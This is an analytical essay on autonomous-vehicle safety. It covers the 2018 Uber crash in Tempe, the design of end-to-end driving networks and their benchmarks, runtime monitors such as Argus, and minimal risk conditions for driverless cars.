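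Together, the two rules made hard braking almost impossible in a real emergency, though either might be defensible alone. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are common. But a situation counted as an emergency only if it already required braking beyond the system's limits, and waiting a second increases the braking needed unless the obstacle moves away or the car can steer around it. By the calculation below, stopping before reaching Herzberg required 0.85 g (0.85 times the acceleration due to gravity) when the delay began and about 4.7 g when it ended, which is about five times what the car could achieve on that road.

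### What braking could have achieved

The following figures are calculated from NTSB data, but the NTSB did not publish them. They ignore the short lag before brakes take effect.

When the ADS registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The recorded speeds imply that it covered about 22.3 metres in the remaining 1.2 seconds. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so stopping within 22.3 metres required

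*a* = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared, or 0.85 g.

Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g there. If the braking is too weak to stop the car in the distance *d* that remains, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*ad*). This gives the following results:

| Response | Calculated result |
|---|---|
| Braking at 0.92 g, starting 1.2 seconds before impact | The car stops after 20.7 metres, about 1.6 metres short of her |
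| Braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting at the same moment | Impact at about 17 mph |
| Braking that builds up from zero at 5 metres per second cubed, starting at the same moment | Impact at about 35 mph |
| Braking at 0.92 g, starting after the one-second delay | Impact at about 36 mph |
| What the car did | Impact at 39 mph |

Under the jerk limit, the car would have lost only 3.8 metres per second before it reached Herzberg, because the braking would still have been building up. The car was already slowing gently for its turn, and if the braking had built up from there, the impact speed would have been about 30 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved rather little unless Uber had also relaxed the jerk limit.

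With both limits in force, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so the ADS had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The straight-line prediction was available 3.9 seconds before the impact, which would have left more than 1.5 seconds to spare. The lost tracking history therefore mattered more than anything that happened in the last 1.2 seconds.

Braking can also prevent a collision by delaying the car, even if the car doesn't stop in time. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear. At her pace, this would have taken a little under 0.4 seconds, and immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have delayed the car by a little over 0.4 seconds. The margin is too small to say that she would have escaped, but immediate braking might have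 turned a collision that the ADS's rules treated as unavoidable into a near miss.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. It worked whenever a person was driving but switched off when Uber's ADS took control.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this arrangement. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to select between braking commands if both systems sent one. Analysts can find this kind of conflict by drawing a control structure, and Uber had evidently noticed this one. Uber resolved it by removing one of the controllers, but its own system did not replace everything that controller could do.

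Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for Herzberg to walk past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

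These results come from the system's manufacturer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB reports that City Safety could avoid or mitigate pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have started. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. An ordinary Volvo would therefore probably have done better that night than the one Uber had modified.

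### The operator

Uber relied mainly on the operator to handle emergencies. Its procedures required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Until the autumn of 2017, each car also carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, gave both jobs to the operator, and used the change to put more test cars on the road.

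The operator in the Tempe crash had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, the last time from 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact.

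The operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the car first detected her. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding. This estimate may be slightly low, because it seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact at full speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Either way, an attentive driver could probably have stopped.

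Uber had reason to doubt that the operator would stay attentive. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and research has consistently found that people monitor automated systems badly and are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's own reviews of cabin video identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and the company dismissed nine of them. It reviewed video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

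In assume-guarantee terms, the ADS's guarantee of safe behaviour in an emergency depended on the assumption that an attentive person would take over. Nobody had shown that this assumption held, and Uber's own records included cases where it did not.

### Poor components

The simplest explanation is that parts of the car were not good enough. IEEE Spectrum describes "a cascade of poor design decisions". Robohub's *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* points out that detecting an obstacle and stopping for it is a basic function that even simple early prototypes should have.

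The specification for predicting pedestrians' movements is hard to excuse because the software had no goal for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber also trained its operators for these encounters, using motorized dummies on a closed course.

On this view, Uber needed a better classifier and a specification that included jaywalking. The case then fits the compositional position quite well, because the remedy is to correct the specification and test again. Uber did this by replaying the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before that time and prevented the simulated collision.

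Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash that its engineers had already studied. The new software also differed from the old in several ways, including how it handled tracking history, so the simulation does not show that better components would have been enough. A better classifier would still sometimes change an object's classification, though less often, and under the old rule each change would have erased the object's history.

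### Faulty interfaces

That rule suggests instead that the failure arose from how the stages interacted. To predict that Herzberg would cross, the prediction stage needed either her past positions or a classification that stayed the same, but the classification stage guaranteed neither. Engineers who had written down what each stage required and guaranteed could have found the mismatch without driving the car. An STPA analyst might have found it by working backward, asking why the software would fail to command braking with a person ahead.

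There were similar gaps elsewhere. The ADS left emergency braking to the operator without telling her, and the brake module could not choose between commands from two systems. In the Conversation article *Boeing crashes and Uber collision show passenger safety relies on corporate promises*, specialists in human interaction with technology attribute the crash to regulators and industry experts who overlooked the risks of that interaction.

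The system should have kept an object's history when its class changed, warned the operator as soon as an emergency began, and given the brake module a rule for ranking its commands. Keeping the history would probably have prevented the crash, even with the same erratic classifier. The missing alert was a serious design flaw, but it probably made little difference to the outcome, because a warning at the start of the delay would have come 1.2 seconds before the impact, only about 0.2 seconds before the operator looked up anyway.

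The evidence does not support using the Tempe crash as proof that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. Strictly speaking, an interface hazard arises between components that each meet their specification. The lack of a reported failure is only weak evidence that the components in Tempe did, because a system can report a disconnected sensor but not that it has mistaken a pedestrian for a bicycle. The NTSB does not describe any accuracy requirement that would settle whether the classifier met its specification. The operator must also count as a component in any analysis that depends on her to brake, and she did not do what Uber's rules required.

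In the Tempe crash, several rules, some of which made sense separately, combined so that neither Uber's automated driving system nor Volvo's system braked for a pedestrian whom the sensors had detected 5.6 seconds before impact. Tests of the lidar or the brakes would not have revealed this combination.

### A company without a safety plan

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, rather than either of these technical explanations, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her. Three failures at Uber contributed: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision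 to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Macrae adds that new software could run on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, and that operators and other staff could not halt testing if they had a safety concern.

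Safety researchers have generally favoured this wider view. *Models and methods for collision analysis* applied eight accident analysis methods to the crash and recommended AcciMap, which charts the decisions of people and organisations throughout the system. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon used this method to shift attention from the operator and the pedestrian to the influences that made the crash possible.

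On this view, Uber should have kept the second operator, monitored the operators' attention while the car was moving, and given someone the authority to ask what would happen if an operator looked away. These measures could have prevented the crash without any change to the software. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place.

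The organisational explanation is weak in that it fits almost any accident. Investigators who look for a poor safety culture after a death will usually find some evidence of one. The NTSB cites Uber's patchy drug testing, for example, although it concluded that operator impairment played no part in the crash. An engineer also cannot learn from a verdict on culture that the tracking-history rule is wrong, but the verdict does help explain why the rule survived. Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers and its supervisors knew that some operators used their phones, but no one had the job of checking this knowledge against the software's assumptions.

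### What the crash can prove

These explanations are compatible. Herzberg would probably have survived, or the impact would have been much less severe, if the system had classified her correctly and consistently, if it had kept her tracking history when her classification changed, if Volvo's own automatic emergency braking had been active, or if the operator had been paying attention. Asking which change would have saved her therefore does not identify a single cause.

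The explanations of the crash matter mainly because they suggest fixes that would prevent different future failures. Adding jaywalking as a possible goal when predicting a pedestrian's path helps protect people who cross in unexpected places. Keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changes helps with anything that is hard to classify, such as a person in a wheelchair or an animal, even if nobody anticipated it. Better supervision of operators helps with any failure that a person has time to notice, but it won't help in later cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

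The Tempe crash is weaker evidence against compositional safety arguments than it may seem. Uber had no formal safety plan, let alone a proof that its components' guarantees fitted together. To make a careful compositional argument, Uber would have had to check the prediction stage's assumptions and whether the operator was paying attention, and it would have found problems with both. The crash is therefore strong evidence that working parts don't guarantee a safe car, but it hardly tests the stricter method, in which engineers show that every assumption holds.

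The crash does show how much that method has to cover. The assumptions that failed concerned a classifier, an operator who was watching television, and the company's checks on that operator. An argument limited to the ADS's hardware and software would have left the operator's attention as an unexamined assumption.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the company had changed most of the rules described above. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

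Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only make an impact less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. By the same calculation, the impact speed in Tempe would have been about 23 mph if the car had braked with the higher jerk limit from the point where the ADS registered the emergency, with deceleration still limited to 7 metres per second squared. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is encouraging, but that result is for speeds of up to 25 mph, where the car has more time to confirm that an obstacle is real.

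After the crash, Uber left Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking on while the ADS was driving. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies worked out which system should have priority when both commanded braking. The incompatibility that had led Uber to switch off the Volvo system was therefore an engineering problem it could solve within nine months.

Two people again rode in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber set up a safety department independent of the development teams and began to introduce a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company. In May 2019 it told the NTSB that this would take another four to five years.

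## Whether end-to-end learning removes interface hazards or hides them

Uber's software lost Elaine Herzberg's tracking history because engineers had written a rule that discarded it whenever her classification changed. Nobody writes such rules for a jointly trained, end-to-end stack. Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that it removes a whole class of interface hazards:

1. A hand-written interface passes on only what its designers chose, and discards the rest of what the sensors captured.
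2. If developers train all the stages together, later stages can learn to use what the interface would have discarded, including uncertainty and history.
3. Hazards caused by lossy interfaces therefore disappear.

Sceptics reply that the network still passes information between its internal stages, but in an unspecified form. They think the hazards remain but engineers can no longer find them by comparing the specifications of two modules. The two claims are compatible, since a stack could have fewer interface hazards that are harder to find.

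### How planning errors reach perception

A network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce an error. Suppose perception turns camera images into a description *z*, using parameters θ, and the planner turns *z* into a path with planning error *L*. In a modular stack, engineers choose θ to make the detections accurate, and *L* plays no part. In a jointly trained stack, they also calculate how *L* changes with θ:

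∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*L*/∂*z* × ∂*z*/∂θ

Training uses this quantity, the gradient, to move θ a small step in the direction that reduces *L*, so perception learns to output information that is useful for planning. The method works only if *z* can change smoothly. A class label can't, because a tiny change in θ almost always leaves a label such as "bicycle" unchanged. The last factor is then zero, so training can't use the planning error to adjust perception.

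*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a design that replaces labels and boxes with queries, which are lists of numbers that the network learns to fill in. An encoder merges the camera images into a bird's-eye view. The network gives each road user a query and updates it from frame to frame until that road user disappears. Other queries represent lanes and crossings. One stage combines all these queries to predict how each road user will move, another predicts which patches of road will be occupied, and the planner starts from a query that represents the car itself. No rule erases a query when an object's class changes, so the Tempe failure could not occur in the same form.

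Hu and colleagues tested several versions on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The planned paths had an average collision rate of 0.94 per cent when each task had its own output branch on shared features, 0.77 per cent when the system planned directly from the images without tracking or prediction, and 0.43 per cent with the full design. *UniTeD* (2026) reported that training perception and planning jointly instead of separately added 2.8 points on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans in recorded traffic.

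These results support the first two premises, with some qualifications. Only part of UniAD is trained on the planning error. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides about the design, marks the encoder as frozen in the second of two training stages, which is the stage that includes planning. The planning error therefore propagates back only as far as the bird's-eye view, where a fixed interface remains.

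UniAD also has a hand-written last step that pushes the planned path away from areas the network predicts will be occupied. In a separate comparison, this step lowered the average collision rate from 0.73 to 0.53 per cent, but moved the paths slightly further from those of the human drivers. Some of UniAD's safety gain thus comes from a map of occupied space, an explicit interface that Hu and colleagues kept.

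A tracker also sometimes loses an object's history by mistakenly giving the object a new identity, because the history is stored under the old one. The full version of UniAD made this mistake 641 times in the test recordings. Joint training seems to have made lost history less common but has not eliminated it.

### Interfaces outside the network

The argument that end-to-end learning removes interface hazards applies only to interfaces between components that are trained together. Cameras still have to deliver images on time and correctly aligned. A network can learn to compensate for a constant delay in its training data, but it contains no explicit statement of that delay. If a developer fits a slower camera, the five-metre error between two correct parts can return, and there is no timing requirement to check the camera against.

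Route instructions are another interface. UniAD receives one of three commands: turn left, turn right or keep forward. When two left turns are close together, "turn left" doesn't specify which one to take.

UniAD and many similar systems output a path, which a separate controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. The wet-road collision, in which software interpreted a locked wheel as meaning the car was stationary, could happen just as easily in software downstream of an end-to-end planner. Remote staff who advise the car are also outside the network.

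Developers add further interfaces on purpose. In 2023 Hu and colleagues still classed the products of Mobileye, Tesla and Nvidia as networks with shared features and a separate branch for each task. Tesla has since moved furthest towards a single network. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, described a network that takes in camera images, the car's motion, sound, maps and navigation, and outputs control commands. He said it can also produce explicit descriptions of the scene, which engineers can inspect.

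The other companies describe mixtures:

- Waymo combines joint training with explicit objects and a separate check on each trajectory.
- Nvidia's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, presented in January 2026, runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety stack.
- Wayve trains a single model that needs no high-definition map. Nissan's planned driver assistance system, announced in 2025, combines it with Nissan's own lidar-based perception.
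- Mobileye keeps perception and driving policy apart, and constrains the policy with explicit safety rules.

These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't tell from them how often the explicit parts overrule the learned ones. Guan and colleagues' survey left out purely proprietary systems when the technical details were too sparse for comparison. But if the accounts are roughly right, "end-to-end" describes how most of these companies train part of the stack. A safety layer that checks a trajectory needs its own picture of the road and a rule for when to intervene, so most of the cars still have interfaces an analyst could include in a control structure.

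### When more information makes driving worse

A planner with more information can drive worse, contrary to what the second premise assumes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an example in which two networks learn to drive by imitating a person. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the person brakes, so the network that can see it learns to brake when the light is on. This network matches the recordings very well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

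Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it. More recordings of the same kind don't expose the mistake, because the light and the braking go together in all of them. They stop going together only when the network's own actions determine what it sees next.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier study that used a video game with realistic streets. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the human driver's actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance that the other network did, with more than twice as many interventions and nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

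This complicates the lesson from Tempe, where the pedestrian's past positions were useful because they showed where she was going. A network that sees the car's own past motion can learn a shortcut, that a moving car usually keeps moving, and may then keep driving when something steps in front of the car.

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) finds this shortcut in designs related to UniAD. It attributes the problem to mixing the car's speed and other motion data into the bird's-eye view early, which lets the planner bypass the scene. The paper instead splits the network into two branches. One plans from the scene, using a bird's-eye view without the car's motion data, and the other relies mainly on that data. A later stage combines the two.

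They restore a boundary that discards information, as does masking the dashboard. Under the first premise, discarded information is a loss, but a network can't misuse information it never receives. A good interface for driving would have kept Herzberg's past positions and withheld the brake light, and somebody has to know enough about driving to make that choice.

De Haan and colleagues propose learning by experiment which inputs a network should use. They train a network that can ignore any selection of its inputs, then try different selections in actual driving, or ask an expert about the situations in which the selections lead to different actions. This works better than adding recordings because it tests causes directly, but bad selections are dangerous to try on a public road. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still lists causal confusion as a hazard. So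 far, each form of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or costly expert advice, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

### Recordings and driving

A network that matches recordings for the wrong reasons will score too high on open-loop tests. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) demonstrated this with a small network that received only the car's own motion and no images. The network did about as well as the leading methods on the usual measures of path error and collision rate.

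UniAD's comparison used those same measures, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. A lower collision rate against recorded traffic doesn't establish that the car would drive more safely. Still, a shortcut available to every version would not by itself explain why the full version did better than the others.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Its success rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction.

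In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems with both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Among seven systems, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With so few systems, this is indistinguishable from no relation. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven, 0.73 metres, but succeeded on 9.5 per cent of routes, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and succeeded on 48.2 per cent.

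NAVSIM's score, which counts collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, matched the driving score much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Some systems still ranked differently on the two scores. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision measure and the third-best NAVSIM score but came fifth on driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's lower place to penalties for slow driving, although the scoring rules they say they used for this comparison count slow driving separately.

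A driving score is also an imperfect measure of safety. Under a stricter version of the scoring rules, two penalties for driving too slowly multiply the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. Recordings may be more useful for comparing closely related networks. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together within one family of designs, but this relation did not hold across families.

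Closed-loop results have improved quickly. The best system in the comparison, SparseDriveV2, succeeded on 70 per cent of Bench2Drive's routes. But Bench2Drive mostly tests situations like those in the training data, so a network can succeed by learning patterns specific to the simulator.

### Unwritten interfaces inside the network

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested for such habits with 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned systems, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent of its original value. The table shows five of these systems and a rule-based planner for comparison.

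| System | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

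Some of the failures look much like interface hazards. On a road completely blocked by vehicles, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. In a modular stack, an engineer could inspect the message between perception and planning to tell which was at fault. But TransFuser++ produces its detections as a by-product, and nothing guarantees that the planner uses them.

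Planning also sometimes succeeded when perception failed. TransFuser++ sometimes avoided a badly parked car even though it had misjudged which way the car was facing. Hu and colleagues report similar recoveries in UniAD, where the planned path stayed reasonable although the tracker had missed an object. This tolerance of upstream errors is an advantage of joint training, but it also means that an engineer can't tell whether a plan is safe by checking whether the detections are correct.

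Having a system explain its driving in words doesn't solve the problem. SimLingo can do this, but when pedestrians walked along its lane, it often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it had collisions in 87 per cent of these cases. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether systems with language models get better driving scores from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language itself.

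Training across a boundary can create a new hazard there. If a planned path comes too close to a kerb, the network can reduce its error by moving the path, but Tang and colleagues point out that it may instead learn to move the kerb on its internal map. The plan and the map would then agree and both be wrong. Separate training doesn't push a mapper toward this mistake, because the planner's error never reaches it. Tang and colleagues add a training task that penalizes the mistake, but don't say how often it occurs.

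Each of these internal exchanges is an interface in the ordinary sense, since one stage depends on what another passes to it, but none has a specification. An assume-guarantee proof needs a statement such as "every gap is within 2 metres of the true gap", and a query's numbers have no units or agreed meaning that such a statement could use. Senczyszyn and colleagues had the same difficulty with their drone, whose learned controller had no separate commands and feedback to analyse.

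### Retraining

A change made to improve planning in a jointly trained network can alter every stage that the gradient reaches, whereas retraining the planner in a modular stack leaves the tracker unchanged.

For example, when Hu and colleagues added planning to a version of UniAD that already did everything else, the standard measure of tracking accuracy barely moved in tests, from 0.359 to 0.358, while the number of mistaken identities fell from 1,057 to 641. In this case the effect was an improvement, but a change elsewhere in the network had greatly altered a kind of error that matters for predicting pedestrians, and the tracking accuracy measure did not show it.

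A developer who retrains such a network to handle emergency vehicles better therefore can't assume that it still handles cyclists as before. Evidence about the old version remains relevant because most behaviour will probably be similar, but the developer has to test the new version broadly to find where it differs. Freezing part of the network, as in UniAD's second stage, limits how far a change can spread.

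### Argus, a monitor for three end-to-end systems

Another response is to accept that the network is opaque and check its output. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added the same monitor to three end-to-end systems: TCP, UniAD and VAD. Because all three output a path and a desired speed, the monitor can check them without inspecting their internals.

Argus has three parts. A hazard monitor builds its own bird's-eye view and predicts the motion of the car and everything around it over the next three seconds. It checks for collisions, missed stop signs or red lights, and stalling in the road. To allow for prediction errors, it gradually enlarges the outlines of all vehicles, with other vehicles growing to as much as double size. A takeover gate blocks the network's path if enough recent checks have found a hazard. A mitigator then drives by explicit rules, steering around obstacles and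 adjusting speed to what is ahead, until a run of checks (20 in the preferred setting) finds the network's plans safe again.

| System | Success on Bench2Drive alone | With Argus |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% |

UniAD's collisions per kilometre fell from 10.7 to 4.9 on routes designed to be hazardous. The headline 150 per cent improvement in driving score is less informative because it averages a 54 per cent gain on Bench2Drive with a 247 per cent gain on much longer routes. On those longer routes, scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no system completed a route successfully.

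The monitor also creates a new interface between two drivers. It detected about 94 per cent of the cases that needed a takeover, but only 64 per cent of takeovers, on average, were necessary by the study's definition. After each takeover, control has to return to a network that did not set the car's current position and speed.

Argus's safety guarantee assumes accurate perception, which an independent check would need to establish. Its bird's-eye view comes from cameras, so low sun could blind the monitor and the driver together. The monitor takes 0.37 seconds per frame, mostly to build that view, and a car at 20 metres per second covers about 7 metres in that time. Its speed rules also set "comfortable" braking at 20 metres per second squared, more than twice what the car in Tempe could achieve on a dry road. The gains in the simulator are convincing, but these settings would have to change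 before anyone could expect similar gains on a street.

Wang and colleagues also attached Argus to Apollo, a modular stack. Argus raised Apollo's success rate on the Bench2Drive routes from 12.7 per cent, slightly below the rates of the three end-to-end systems, to 36.8 per cent. Apollo was not trained on this simulator, so the comparison may be unfair. Even so, such a monitor seems to help against weak driving in general, so its success is only weak evidence about whether end-to-end learning hides hazards.

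### Mobileye's case for division

Mobileye's main argument for a divided system is that engineers can prove the driving policy safe, assuming correct perception, and need statistical evidence only for perception. A single network has no interface at which to separate perception from policy.

Mobileye added two objections to end-to-end training in 2024. The first is that a network that imitates people learns common behaviour, including faults such as rolling through stop signs, and may treat rare but correct behaviour as noise. Developers then have to filter the recordings by hand, which moves the hand-written rules from the car into the training data. The second is that a network with several kinds of sensor tends to rely on whichever is easiest to learn from, so the others add less redundancy than one would expect from their number.

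Tesla's Elluswamy replies that the boundary between perception and planning is badly defined. In one of his examples, a car can either drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane. A list of objects may not contain what the planner needs to decide, and engineers would struggle to write a rule for every such trade-off. Mobileye's proof doesn't address this problem because it assumes that perception has already described the scene correctly.

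*Fail2Drive* is relevant to both sides of this question. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects with exact positions, as a planner in a modular stack might, and it had the largest relative fall in success of the seven learned systems. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. The planner had learned to change lanes for cones, and its clean interface did not prevent the failure.

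The rule-based planner had exact information, and its performance hardly declined. This supports Mobileye's preference for an explicit policy only weakly, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the rules to handle these very scenarios. Together, the results suggest that how the planner gets its rules matters more than whether a boundary separates it from perception.

Mobileye's point about proof still holds. As a compromise, Guan and colleagues suggest asking which interfaces must remain stable for safety and debugging. Developers can train a network jointly and still require it to output occupied space, lanes or candidate paths. The value of these outputs depends on whether the planner uses them, which it may not do if they are only by-products.

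### Fewer hazards, and harder to find

End-to-end learning plausibly leaves fewer interface hazards between software stages. Joint training lets a planner use details that a bounding box and class label would discard, and the gains in UniAD and *UniTeD* are consistent with this. But those gains were measured on recorded traffic, and the argument doesn't apply to interfaces with sensors, controllers or safety layers. Even inside the network, it is too strong to say that interface hazards disappear, since one planner ignored a detected vehicle.

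The evidence better supports the claim that the remaining hazards are harder to find, at least by analysis in advance. Engineers could have discovered Uber's tracking-history rule by reading it, but the rule "change lanes when there are cones" isn't written down anywhere, and Gerstenecker and colleagues found it by removing the cones. Their paired tests exposed many such hazards, so they can be found, but somebody first has to think of removing the cones. Modular stacks with learned detectors and planners share this problem, though their engineers can at least test each part against a stated requirement.

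A fair test of whether end-to-end learning removes interface hazards or hides them would compare two stacks trained on the same data with the same sensors, one with hand-written interfaces and the other trained jointly. Both would drive in closed loop on routes that target particular interfaces, for instance with a pedestrian whose appearance keeps changing or images that arrive late. If joint training removes the hazard, the jointly trained stack should do better on familiar routes and keep its advantage on routes that depart from the training data, whereas that advantage should shrink or vanish on the unfamiliar routes if the hazard is only hidden. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

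Engineers could also intervene inside the network by deleting the query for one pedestrian, or shifting its encoded position by two metres, and checking whether the plan responds as it should. If the plan never changed, they would know that an internal interface was faulty even if the car had not yet hit anyone. Repeating these tests after each retraining would show whether an improvement in one place had damaged another. The number of tests also matters, because 300 routes without a failure show only that the failure rate on such routes is probably below 1 per cent.

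## When stopping or pulling over is itself the hazard

Developers cannot test a driving system for every fault, so they add a fallback that stops the car when the system can no longer drive normally. A faulty car is usually safer stopped than moving, but stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous, and so can driving to a better one. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

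### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition". After the fallback, either a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to this condition to lower the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". A Level 4 system must be able to reach it without a user's help, including when the car leaves its operational design domain. The definition does not specify where the car must stop, so depending on the circumstances it can stop in its current path, leave the active lanes, or drive back to its depot.

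Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the risk remaining in a minimal risk condition need not be minimal, despite the name. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise distinguishes this condition from a safe state, since the risk may still exceed the accepted limit. The definition in *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, is slightly broader than SAE International's because it aims to reduce the risk of a collision "or other loss". That wording more clearly covers further harm to someone the car has already hit.

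An automated car can stop without reaching a minimal risk condition. SAE International treats emergency braking for another road user as part of an ADS's normal driving, and the trip can continue once the road is clear. A driverless car may pause mid-trip to wait for advice from a remote assistant. Because the trip has not ended, the pause is not necessarily a minimal risk condition, even if the car blocks a lane for several minutes. If a catastrophic failure disables the ADS, a separate vehicle function may brake the car to a stop in its path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy.

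A driver approaching from behind sees a stationary car, whatever kind of stop it has made. The industry has struggled to name the different kinds of stop, and SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offers a taxonomy of them.

### One response to many faults

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might need its fallback, including power failures, flash ice and violent interference by passengers. Proving that the car could keep driving safely in all of these situations would be extremely hard. With a fallback, developers only have to show that the system notices the problem and can carry out one manoeuvre.

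That manoeuvre is also fairly easy to test. Engineers can disconnect a sensor on a test track and record how hard the car brakes and where it stops. The 2024 standard ISO 23793-1 covers minimal risk manoeuvres, and iTeh Standards recommends it in its catalogue to laboratories that design performance tests for them. In a compositional argument, a fallback looks like the ideal component, because one well-tested part covers the failures of all the others.

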